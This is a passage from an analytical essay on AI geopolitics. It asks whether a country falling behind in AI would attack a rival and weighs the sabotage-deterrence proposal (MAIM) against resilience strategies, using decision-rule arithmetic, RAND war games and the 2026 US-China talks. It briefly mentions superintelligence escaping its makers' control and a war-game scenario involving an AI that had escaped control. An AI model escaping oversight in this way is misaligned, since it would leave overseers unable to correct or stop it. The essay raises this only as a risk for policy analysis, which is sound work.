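The three main cases all ended peacefully, and choosing cases by their outcome can make shared features look like causes. For example, all three governments had peaceful alternatives, but having alternatives does not guarantee restraint. Israel bombed Osirak when it could have continued with diplomacy.

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Gray finds it hard to name any war in which prevention was not a motive. Both claims are based only on wars that happened, so they leave out the governments that feared decline and did not attack.

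Suppose that 100 governments see a rival pulling ahead and ten of them attack. The attack rate is one in ten, but finding it requires studying all 100 cases. Someone who studies only the ten wars will find fear of decline in every one and may conclude that such fear is extremely dangerous, while someone who studies only the other 90 cases will conclude that it is harmless.

Missing records make the bias worse. A historian writing in 1970 would have found little sign that Kennedy's government had discussed attacking China, because the most detailed account didn't appear until around the start of 2001. If Chinese leaders have discussed attacking American AI companies, the public might not learn of it for decades.

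Among the contrast cases, American restraint towards China in 1963–64 shows that a state may hold back even when its target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Japan's case shows that a weaker state may attack a stronger one when it thinks it has run out of alternatives. But in American and Soviet planning against China, the country considering force was well ahead of its target. Burdette and Demelash see a similar pattern in their scenarios for advanced AI, in which a country seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's.

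The Soviet Union in 1983 and China after 2022 faced an opponent that could destroy them, but both had ways to respond without force. Japan thought it had none, but it did not face nuclear retaliation. History therefore offers little direct evidence about what a government would do if it expected a ruinous loss, saw no peaceful way to avoid it and knew that an attack might lead to its own destruction.

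## Would falling behind in AI give a country more reason to attack?

Falling behind in AI could give a country more reason to attack if its leaders believed that the rival's lead would be overwhelming and permanent. There is little public sign that Chinese leaders believe this today. RAND researchers consider a preventive war over AI unlikely. They think a country defending a monopoly on advanced AI is more likely to start such a war than a country trying to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

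### Why waiting could look worse

The fear is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as very capable people, and superintelligence, which would do it far better than anyone. The first country to build either might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest mention new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and skilful foreign influence campaigns as possible sources of such a lead. At worst, the leader could threaten a rival's survival as a state. Patell and Guest stress that nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is possible, since its holder would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear.

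The other worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that write software and run experiments help build better AI systems, which in turn help build the next, and progress becomes very rapid. Rendall and colleagues think the growing role of coding agents in AI development may be an early stage of this, and note that the same loop could speed up the design and production of chips. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast in the five years after AI surpassed people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant inventions still have to be manufactured and procured.

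A country would lose more by staying behind if AI gave its rival a decisive advantage. After Sputnik, the United States feared that it would become more vulnerable, and China lost access to the best chips in 2022, but neither expected to lose its independence as a result.

An intelligence explosion would also make catching up harder. The best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind American ones in mid-2026. If American progress became ten times as fast, a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the old speed. China might have its own explosion six months later, but the United States could use its lead in the meantime. Soviet planners, by contrast, thought they had about nine years before any American missile shield.

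### The decision rule with numbers for AI

Under the rule used for the historical cases, an attack is worthwhile only if (*s* − *q*) × *L* > *C*. Suppose a lagging power's leaders expect to lose 90 percent of what they value if the gap remains (*L* = 0.9). They see a 10 percent chance of closing it peacefully (*q* = 0.1) and a 40 percent chance of closing it by attacking (*s* = 0.4). The gain from attacking is (0.4 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.27, more than 13 times the 0.02 in the first example.

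A country that already expects to lose so much also has less left to lose in a nuclear war. Even if it attacks, the country in this example expects to lose 0.54, because the attack has a 60 percent chance of failing. A nuclear war that destroyed everything would add 0.46 to that loss. If that is the only additional harm, attacking is the better choice as long as the chance of nuclear war is below 0.27 ÷ 0.46, or about 59 percent. In the first example, a 3 percent risk was enough to make attacking a mistake.

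The table changes one assumption at a time by ten percentage points.

| Assumption changed | Highest risk of nuclear war at which an attack still pays |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59% |
| Chance that the attack works falls to 30% (*s*) | 49% |
| Loss from staying behind falls to 80% (*L*) | 46% |
| Chance of catching up peacefully rises to 20% (*q*) | 39% |

The chance of catching up matters most. If it rose to 40 percent, the same as the attack's chance of success, no loss would be large enough to justify attacking. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a lagging country is more dangerous when it believes the lead is permanent than when it believes the lead is large.

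### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash reached a similar view without using numbers. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which their analysis rests:

- The expected shift in the balance of power, including its speed and how long it would last, which affects both *L* and *q*.
- How well different kinds of preventive action would work, which is *s*.
- What they would cost, which is *C*.
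- Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes the rival making extreme demands once it is stronger, and so affects *L*.

The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The danger is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind can then expect to have time to respond. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that much depends on whether national leaders come to believe in AGI. This gives their advisers an awkward choice, because helping officials understand how powerful AI might become could also make them more willing to attack.

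Burdette and Demelash based their low estimate of the chance of war on three scenarios. The final version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept that estimate and the finding that states seem more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

That difference fits the decision rule. A country that already has AGI knows it works, and might use it to make an attack more effective or retaliation less likely. A lagging power would have to attack a stronger opponent while guessing what that opponent's system could do. The lagging power is therefore more likely to be the target of a preventive attack than to launch one.

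But the fear of becoming a target could give the lagging power a reason to act. If Chinese leaders thought an American government with AGI would bomb or sabotage Chinese data centres to keep its monopoly, they would have more to lose by waiting. They might hide and disperse those data centres, or consider striking before the United States was ready.

The study's estimate remains a judgement because there is no record of similar crises to check it against. Another RAND paper, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, points out that uncertainty about AGI could lead leaders to attack because they cannot rule out the worst, or to hold back because they will not risk a war over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

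### Would a rival accept a large lead?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into a prediction that states will behave like this anyway and a recommendation to make the resulting standoff more stable.

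Falling behind in AI might give a country more reason to attack, mainly because a rival with a large enough lead could cancel its nuclear deterrent. A superintelligent system might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that nothing could get through. The Soviet Union feared the same of SDI, but a single AI system might produce several such threats at once.

Superintelligence could also escape its makers' control, which gives rivals a motive to attack that had no equivalent in the three historical cases. A Soviet leader would have had little to fear from a missile shield if he trusted Reagan completely, but even complete trust in the American government might not stop a Chinese leader from fearing an American AI project that its own engineers could not control.

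Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But they doubt that nuclear-armed rivals would go to war over AI, partly because computer research looks harmless.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly predict sabotage, and the RAND study's low estimate is for war, so the two disagree less than it first seems. A government might secretly damage a rival's data centre many times without either country starting a war. But the prediction of sabotage assumes that it would work well enough to be worth the risk.

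James Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, doubts that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI would not make a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence possible. An attacker could not rehearse such a strike under real conditions and would have to succeed almost completely the first time. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Soviet engineers planned to use similar methods against SDI.

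If Fearon is right, even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so *L* is much smaller than the most alarming forecasts imply. Rendall and colleagues object that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to nuclear forces may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason for doubt, but it does not make a disarming strike likely. A more practical worry is that decoys and new submarines take years to build, and in an intelligence explosion the defender might have only months. China's deterrent is also much smaller than the Soviet one was, so it has less room for error.

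Whatever AI might do to nuclear weapons later, the leader's existing arsenal also protects its data centres while the AI is still in development.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI. In the rule's terms, Russia's *q* is lower. But Russia's nuclear arsenal is far larger than China's, so it should be less afraid of being disarmed.

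### Ways to catch up

A lagging power can also hope that the leader will be slow to use what it has built. Armed forces have to buy new systems, test them and train people to use them, which could take years even if the underlying AI improved in weeks. OpenAI observes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic growth have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. Such changes can be enormous, but they usually leave rivals time to respond.

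Espionage could shorten the lag. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy could copy it without paying to train it. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. In the longer run, they expect better methods to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Distillation, which Chinese developers already use, is another shortcut. These shortcuts raise *q*, which makes an attack less attractive. They are less useful if the leader keeps its best models secret, as it might during an intelligence explosion. A country that stole a model would also need chips to run it, and China has far fewer than the United States.

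### What do leaders believe?

In public, Chinese leaders do not talk or act as if they are trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that almost all claims that China is in such a race came from people and organizations linked to the United States. Some of them, especially in the technology industry, benefit from the idea, much as the US Air Force benefited from claims of a missile gap.

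Beijing's efforts to discourage purchases from Nvidia also suggest that it doesn't expect anyone to win the AI race within two or three years. If it did, it would be unlikely to give up computing power now for a stronger domestic chip industry later.

This evidence has limits. A government that feared a decisive American lead might keep quiet about it, and Chinese commentators have begun to discuss superintelligence more openly. Chinese leaders could also pick up the fear from Americans. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and President Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American companies' achievements can also look like the government's from abroad. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military experts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, according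 to research cited by Patell and Guest.

American officials mostly describe the gap as small. In July 2026 Representative Michael McCaul said China was three to five months behind, which he called "not very long, in my judgment" (Defense One, 2026). If Chinese leaders agree, they have good reason to keep racing and little reason to attack.

Beliefs about who is ahead in AI could change quickly, and it would be hard to tell whether they were right. An AI system's abilities are much harder to measure than a bomber fleet, which Eisenhower could count in photographs. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could look at the same systems and reach opposite conclusions.

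In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her remedy depends on openness, but governments are least likely to be open when they think they are close to a breakthrough. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Karl Mueller points out that a country might attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible.

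### RAND's exercises

RAND has run exercises to test how people might reason in such a crisis. Rich Girven of RAND says it had run 52 by late 2025, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which 10 to 16 people take part, usually playing members of the National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. The group responds to a crisis, learns of a new development and then recommends what the president should do.

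The scenario closest to a lagging power's problem is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants first read intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company said it had already reached AGI and wanted government help. In their *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures, and were more willing to consider measures that could destabilize relations with China. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

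These results support the idea that beliefs about a lasting lead drive the demand for drastic action, but they do not show how often a real government would attack. Girven describes the purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". The players in Two Moonshots were advising an American president, with two hours to play and nothing at stake. They also learned halfway through that an American company might be ahead. The exercise provides little evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they thought they had lost.

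In four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, participants had to respond to a huge cyberattack before they knew who was behind it. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control. A government that already expected sabotage could easily mistake an accident for an attack.

### Could the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise restraint. It would face an extreme version of the commitment problem, because the promise would have to hold after AI had made the United States so powerful that other countries could barely constrain it. The promise would also have to survive changes of government and the effect of so much power on the people who held it.

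Governments often try to prove their intentions with costly signals, actions that a government with different intentions would be unwilling to take. For example, a state that mobilizes troops in a crisis shows that it cares enough about the outcome to bear the expense. Costly signals work badly for proving restraint. Suppose that using a decisive lead against rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. If the government spent 20 on a gesture of goodwill, rivals still couldn't tell which kind it was, because an aggressive government would also spend 20 to avoid being attacked before it could use its lead.

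A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is more useful, but in this example it would have to exceed 100. Damage to the country's reputation might not be enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States would need other countries' trust less.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But an aggressive U.S. government might take them back by force, and if AI had made the United States far richer, losing chips that are very expensive today might matter little to it. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement now.

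The United States could also try to build AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help attack other countries. Rivals would have to confirm that the systems they knew about had these limits and that no secret systems existed, which might require monitoring much of the computing power in the United States. Even a harmless system might help design a successor without the same limits.

More ordinary measures include giving Congress more say over a first strike, appointing officials with a record of restraint and training AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Some measures could backfire. For instance, strict new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were close.

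The promise does not have to be perfect, because a rival will also doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the other country would get one. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it and a 50 percent chance that it would use it to threaten China's survival. The combined chance is 12.5 percent. If American restraint halves the last figure, the combined chance, and with it this part of *L*, falls to about 6 percent. The promise also only needs to last until China catches up or finds another source of strength.

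The leading country can also make itself less vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and focus on avoiding disaster, whether or not it wins the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends restraint, assurance and resilience over the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

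Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on AI safety, since no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This help was more credible than Reagan's offer to share SDI, because the United States plainly gained from safer Soviet weapons.

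### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

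Most of this is cheap talk by Patell and Guest's standard, meaning statements a government can make without giving anything up, which therefore prove little. Patell and Guest still see value in regular diplomacy because it gives each side repeated evidence of the other's intentions and creates the contacts needed to negotiate something more substantial. The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, because it could help a government find out whether a sudden failure was an accident or sabotage before retaliating.

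A binding agreement would be much harder. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, so rules on AI would mostly hold back the United States. Chinese officials could reply that Washington changed its chip rules almost every year after 2022. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Fearon's chapter, point out that military and civilian AI are often the same systems, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognizable.

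RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that both countries will keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. The 2026 talks may help build that understanding. But keeping humans in charge of military decisions would not stop either country from gaining a decisive advantage, and neither government has publicly said how it would use one.

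## Could an attack stop a rival's AI programme?

An attack could probably set a rival's AI programme back by weeks or months, but stopping it for years would take something close to a major war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless rely on the threat of sabotage in their proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Critics doubt that governments could carry out the threat at the right moment and fear that doing so might start a war. Cyberattacks give a lagging power an option that earlier governments lacked, but they are better suited to slowing a rival than to stopping one.

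### What an AI programme depends on

To train a leading model, a developer needs many advanced chips, data centres that can power and cool them, and researchers who know how to use them. Training produces the model's parameters, or weights. The developer then needs more chips and power to run the model for as long as anyone uses it.

There is little experience to go on, so the delays in this table are rough.

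| Loss | Likely delay | What limits the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A corrupted training run | Days or weeks | Developers can restart from a saved copy |
| Power to one site | Days to months | Some work can move elsewhere |
| One large data centre | Months | Other sites can take over, and the owner can rebuild |
| Most large data centres | Years | The designs and the researchers' knowledge survive |
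| The supply of new chips | Months or years | Existing chips keep working |
| One copy of the weights | Almost none | Developers keep other copies |
| Some leading researchers | Uncertain | Several companies know similar methods |

Training is the easiest part of an AI programme to repair. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, David Abecassis points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good version. If saboteurs corrupt a 100-day run on day 60 and engineers notice on day 70, the developer loses ten days, plus the time it takes to find the cause. Damage that nobody notices could be worse. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests that a rival might tamper with a model, or merely claim to have done so, making its owner afraid to use it for military work.

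Chips are harder to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of them, the country would recover the loss in about two months. Destroying half would set it back a year. Cutting off all new chips for a year would also leave it with half as many as it would otherwise have had, without anyone bombing a data centre. American export controls have already slowed China's growth in computing power in this way.

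### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the three published their proposal. Under it, a government would respond to a rival's bid for superintelligence in escalating steps, beginning by spying on the project. If it found something alarming, it could secretly sabotage the training of models, then openly launch cyberattacks, then strike data centres or their power supply. In the extreme case, it would attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to go further.

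The threat of attack should deter racing because a government has little reason to start a project that it expects rivals to wreck before completion. This is deterrence by denial, in which an opponent holds back because it expects to fail. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the fear of punishment, which applies even if the opponent succeeds.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, place data centres far from cities and open them to inspection. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja describe the arrangement as a way to gain some years until countries can agree on limits that each can verify. Inspections could eventually supplement spying, but countries would still rely on the threat of sabotage to enforce the agreed limits.

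They call the threatened attacks preemption and compare them with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Under RAND's distinction in *Striking First*, most would be preventive rather than preemptive, because the rival would not be about to strike.

### How would a rival know when to act?

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. MIRI objects that AI already helps researchers and will help a little more with each new model. A developer could move towards full automation in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. By the time the recursion was obvious, it might be too late to respond.

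Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and better tools can add abilities after training ends. A foreign government would have to judge those abilities from outside, and a photograph of a data centre shows its rough size but little about what its chips are doing.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. To avoid this, the government would have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail than self-defence.

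Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be. No one has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid.

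That example shows that vague threats can work, but the power grid is an easier case because both countries would notice a national blackout. A research programme that becomes slightly more automated every month produces no such event, so a government might act years too early or not at all. Michael Mazarr, who criticized the proposal with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

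### Would a delay be enough?

A threat of sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a government that thinks it could win everything, and the more winning is worth, the more reliable the threat has to be. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and racing costs 10. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of making the project fail, the remaining 20 percent chance of winning is worth 20, which is still more than the cost of racing. The government will race unless the chance of failure is above 90 percent. If winning is worth 1,000, the chance of failure has to be above 99 percent to deter it.

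Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a government that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that carries on and has its programme wrecked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals could threaten to sabotage only fully automated research. A developer that complied would then give up less, because it could keep making progress by slower and safer methods. Protecting a project against sabotage also takes money and time, which makes racing less attractive even if no attack ever comes.

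This is a good answer if the slower methods are nearly as rewarding, but much weaker if automated research offers world dominance, the possibility that motivated the proposal.

Abecassis has watched both sides sabotage each other in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The sabotage slowed progress, but he has yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results depend on what the exercises' designers assumed sabotage could do.

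A delay can still matter if it closes the gap between the leader and its rival. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by eight months, the lagging power ends up two months ahead. But if the leader retaliates and delays its rival by eight months too, it regains its six-month lead. Such an exchange would probably favour the United States over China. The United States has received about seven times as much of the world's new AI computing power as China since 2022, so losing the same number of chips would set it back less.

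#### Copies and dispersed computing

A country can also make its AI harder to destroy. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that developers could rebuild a data centre, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put computers underground. A country that fell behind could steal the leader's weights instead of attacking its buildings. A defender of MAIM replied under their article that theft is a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

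In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude that deterrence might slow AI development but could not stop it permanently. Better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the hardware needed for any given ability, and destroying data centres does not erase those improvements. A country could eventually surpass today's best models without an enormous site that a rival could find.

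Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, for now, the largest data centres use too much power and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Hardening them would be slow and expensive. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Damaging the few sites that train the most advanced models might delay the next generation, but a country with hundreds of other data centres could keep running its existing models and start training again. An attacker might think this delay worthwhile if it feared one particular project, but it would gain much less if it feared its rival's general superiority in AI.

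### Would sabotage escalate?

The leader could discourage a lagging power from sabotage by threatening to punish it. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear policy as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

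Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how better security could lead a rival to use missiles. Advanced AI might find and repair weaknesses in its own developer's computers so quickly that spies and hackers could no longer get in. A rival that still wanted to stop the project would then have no other option. It might also fire at the wrong place, for example if the developer had begun hiding its work and the rival guessed the location wrongly.

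Hendrycks and Khoja think many of these complaints are about racing to superintelligence, not about MAIM. They argue that governments would have the same fears and the same poor intelligence if nobody had ever proposed MAIM, and that agreed steps would at least make a sudden attack less likely. This is a fair defence of discussing red lines in advance, but a weaker defence of encouraging governments to see sabotage as a normal response to a rival's research, since they mostly do not see it that way today.

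Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He saw about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

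Delaney's figures also imply a 17 percent chance of the more dangerous outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The figures are one researcher's judgements, and he thought China much more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles. But they show that the peaceful ending does not necessarily follow from the first two steps of the argument.

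### Cyberattack as an option between racing and war

An attack could have delayed Soviet rocketry in 1957 or American laser research in 1983, but it could not have erased what the engineers had learned. Knowledge of AI would also survive an attack. However, AI models need a continuous supply of computing power to run, whereas a satellite stays in orbit even if the factory that built it is bombed. An attack on data centres could therefore remove some of a rival's existing capabilities as well as delay new ones.

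A cyberattack could let a state interfere with a rival's laboratory from thousands of miles away without anyone being sure who had done it. Eisenhower and Andropov had no such option. They could have ordered sabotage, but that would have meant getting agents or explosives into closely guarded sites. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas a missile strike on a civilian data centre would break with every current expectation.

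In the first example of the decision rule, an attack that raised the chance of closing the gap from 50 to 60 percent was a mistake if it carried a 3 percent risk of nuclear war. Suppose a cyberattack raises the chance only to 55 percent, but with a 0.1 percent risk of nuclear war. With a fifth of everything the country values at stake, as before, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, ten times the expected loss of 0.001. The cyberattack is the better choice, despite being less effective, because it carries a much lower risk of nuclear war.

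However, if the country needed 20 such attacks to get the same benefit, the risks would add up to about a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, and the campaign would no longer be worthwhile.

Cyberattacks have also achieved less than their reputation suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very few have had a large impact, even during wars between states with skilled hackers. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran kept enriching uranium, and the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

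An attack is also harder for a lagging power in AI because the leader is likely to be better at hacking, as American models were in the joint British and American test of Kimi K3. Sabotage can expose a spy's hidden access to a company's computers, and a country that depends on stolen research to catch up might lose more from being locked out than it gained by delaying its rival by a few weeks.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), uses game theory to show why the United States and China might sabotage each other anyway. In the simplest version of the model, their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The rivalry becomes less stable when the model includes powerful new weapons or the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation can become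 possible when it includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or AI with the wrong goals.

There is little public sign of sabotage, which is odd if sabotage is so attractive. MIRI asks why states have not yet gone beyond export controls to stop each other's AI progress. Some operations may have stayed secret. The simpler explanation is that neither the US nor the Chinese government has believed the stakes were high enough, which fits the lack of evidence that Chinese leaders expect to lose everything.

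Cyberattacks therefore make it much easier to hinder a rival's AI programme, but hardly any easier to stop it. A government that wanted to be certain of stopping it would still have to consider physical attacks, and would face much the same danger of retaliation as Soviet leaders did in 1983.

### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The United States gained this ability after Sputnik by putting bombers on alert and missiles on submarines. Frelinger and Mueller draw on that experience in their AGI Rideout proposal. They want the United States to protect the AI industry and develop defences against the new military capabilities that AI might give a rival. They would not try to slow AI down.

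*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous and mostly critical review, describes the practical measures. The government would help harden and disperse AI infrastructure, build in spare capacity and protect key staff. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses.

The case for the plan is that an all-out race depends on too many things going right, while resilience is useful either way. The United States would have to reach AGI first, gain a large advantage quickly and keep it, while rivals refrained from attacking and society coped with the disruption. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

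The plan's most serious weakness is that in an intelligence explosion, a rival might develop new weapons faster than anyone could build defences, even though resilience gives a country time to adapt. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Rideout might then only postpone defeat. Mazarr considers this scenario unlikely because he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armed forces.

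The review also says it is contradictory to doubt that spies could recognize AGI but rely on them to spot dangerous uses of AI. This criticism is weaker because a new weapon usually needs tests and factories, which are easier to observe than a model's general ability. Rideout would still have little warning of a weapon made entirely of software.

Frelinger and Mueller present the strategy as relatively cheap, but spare data centres and stronger buildings cost a lot, and chips that are far apart work together less efficiently. Private companies own most of the infrastructure and would have to accept the expense and lost efficiency while competing with one another. A new agency might also slow the decisions it was meant to speed up.

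Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, which adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace rested on each side's confidence that its forces would survive a first strike, so neither had to rush, and a standing threat to strike first would destroy that confidence.

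Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. They want each country's most dangerous projects to remain vulnerable, while Rideout would protect the whole industry. The Cold War supports both sides. Protecting bombers made war less likely because it preserved the ability to retaliate, but the plan to protect the whole country with SDI alarmed Moscow because it might have made an American first strike safe.

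How threatening it looks to protect an AI data centre depends on what the centre does. If it runs hospitals, banks and military communications, protecting it is like protecting bombers, since it lets the country withstand an attack. If it is training a system that might find a rival's submarines, Beijing could see the same protection much as Moscow saw SDI. Rideout would be less provocative if the United States began by protecting power grids and nuclear command systems, and let Chinese inspectors see enough of its hardened training sites to know what they were for.
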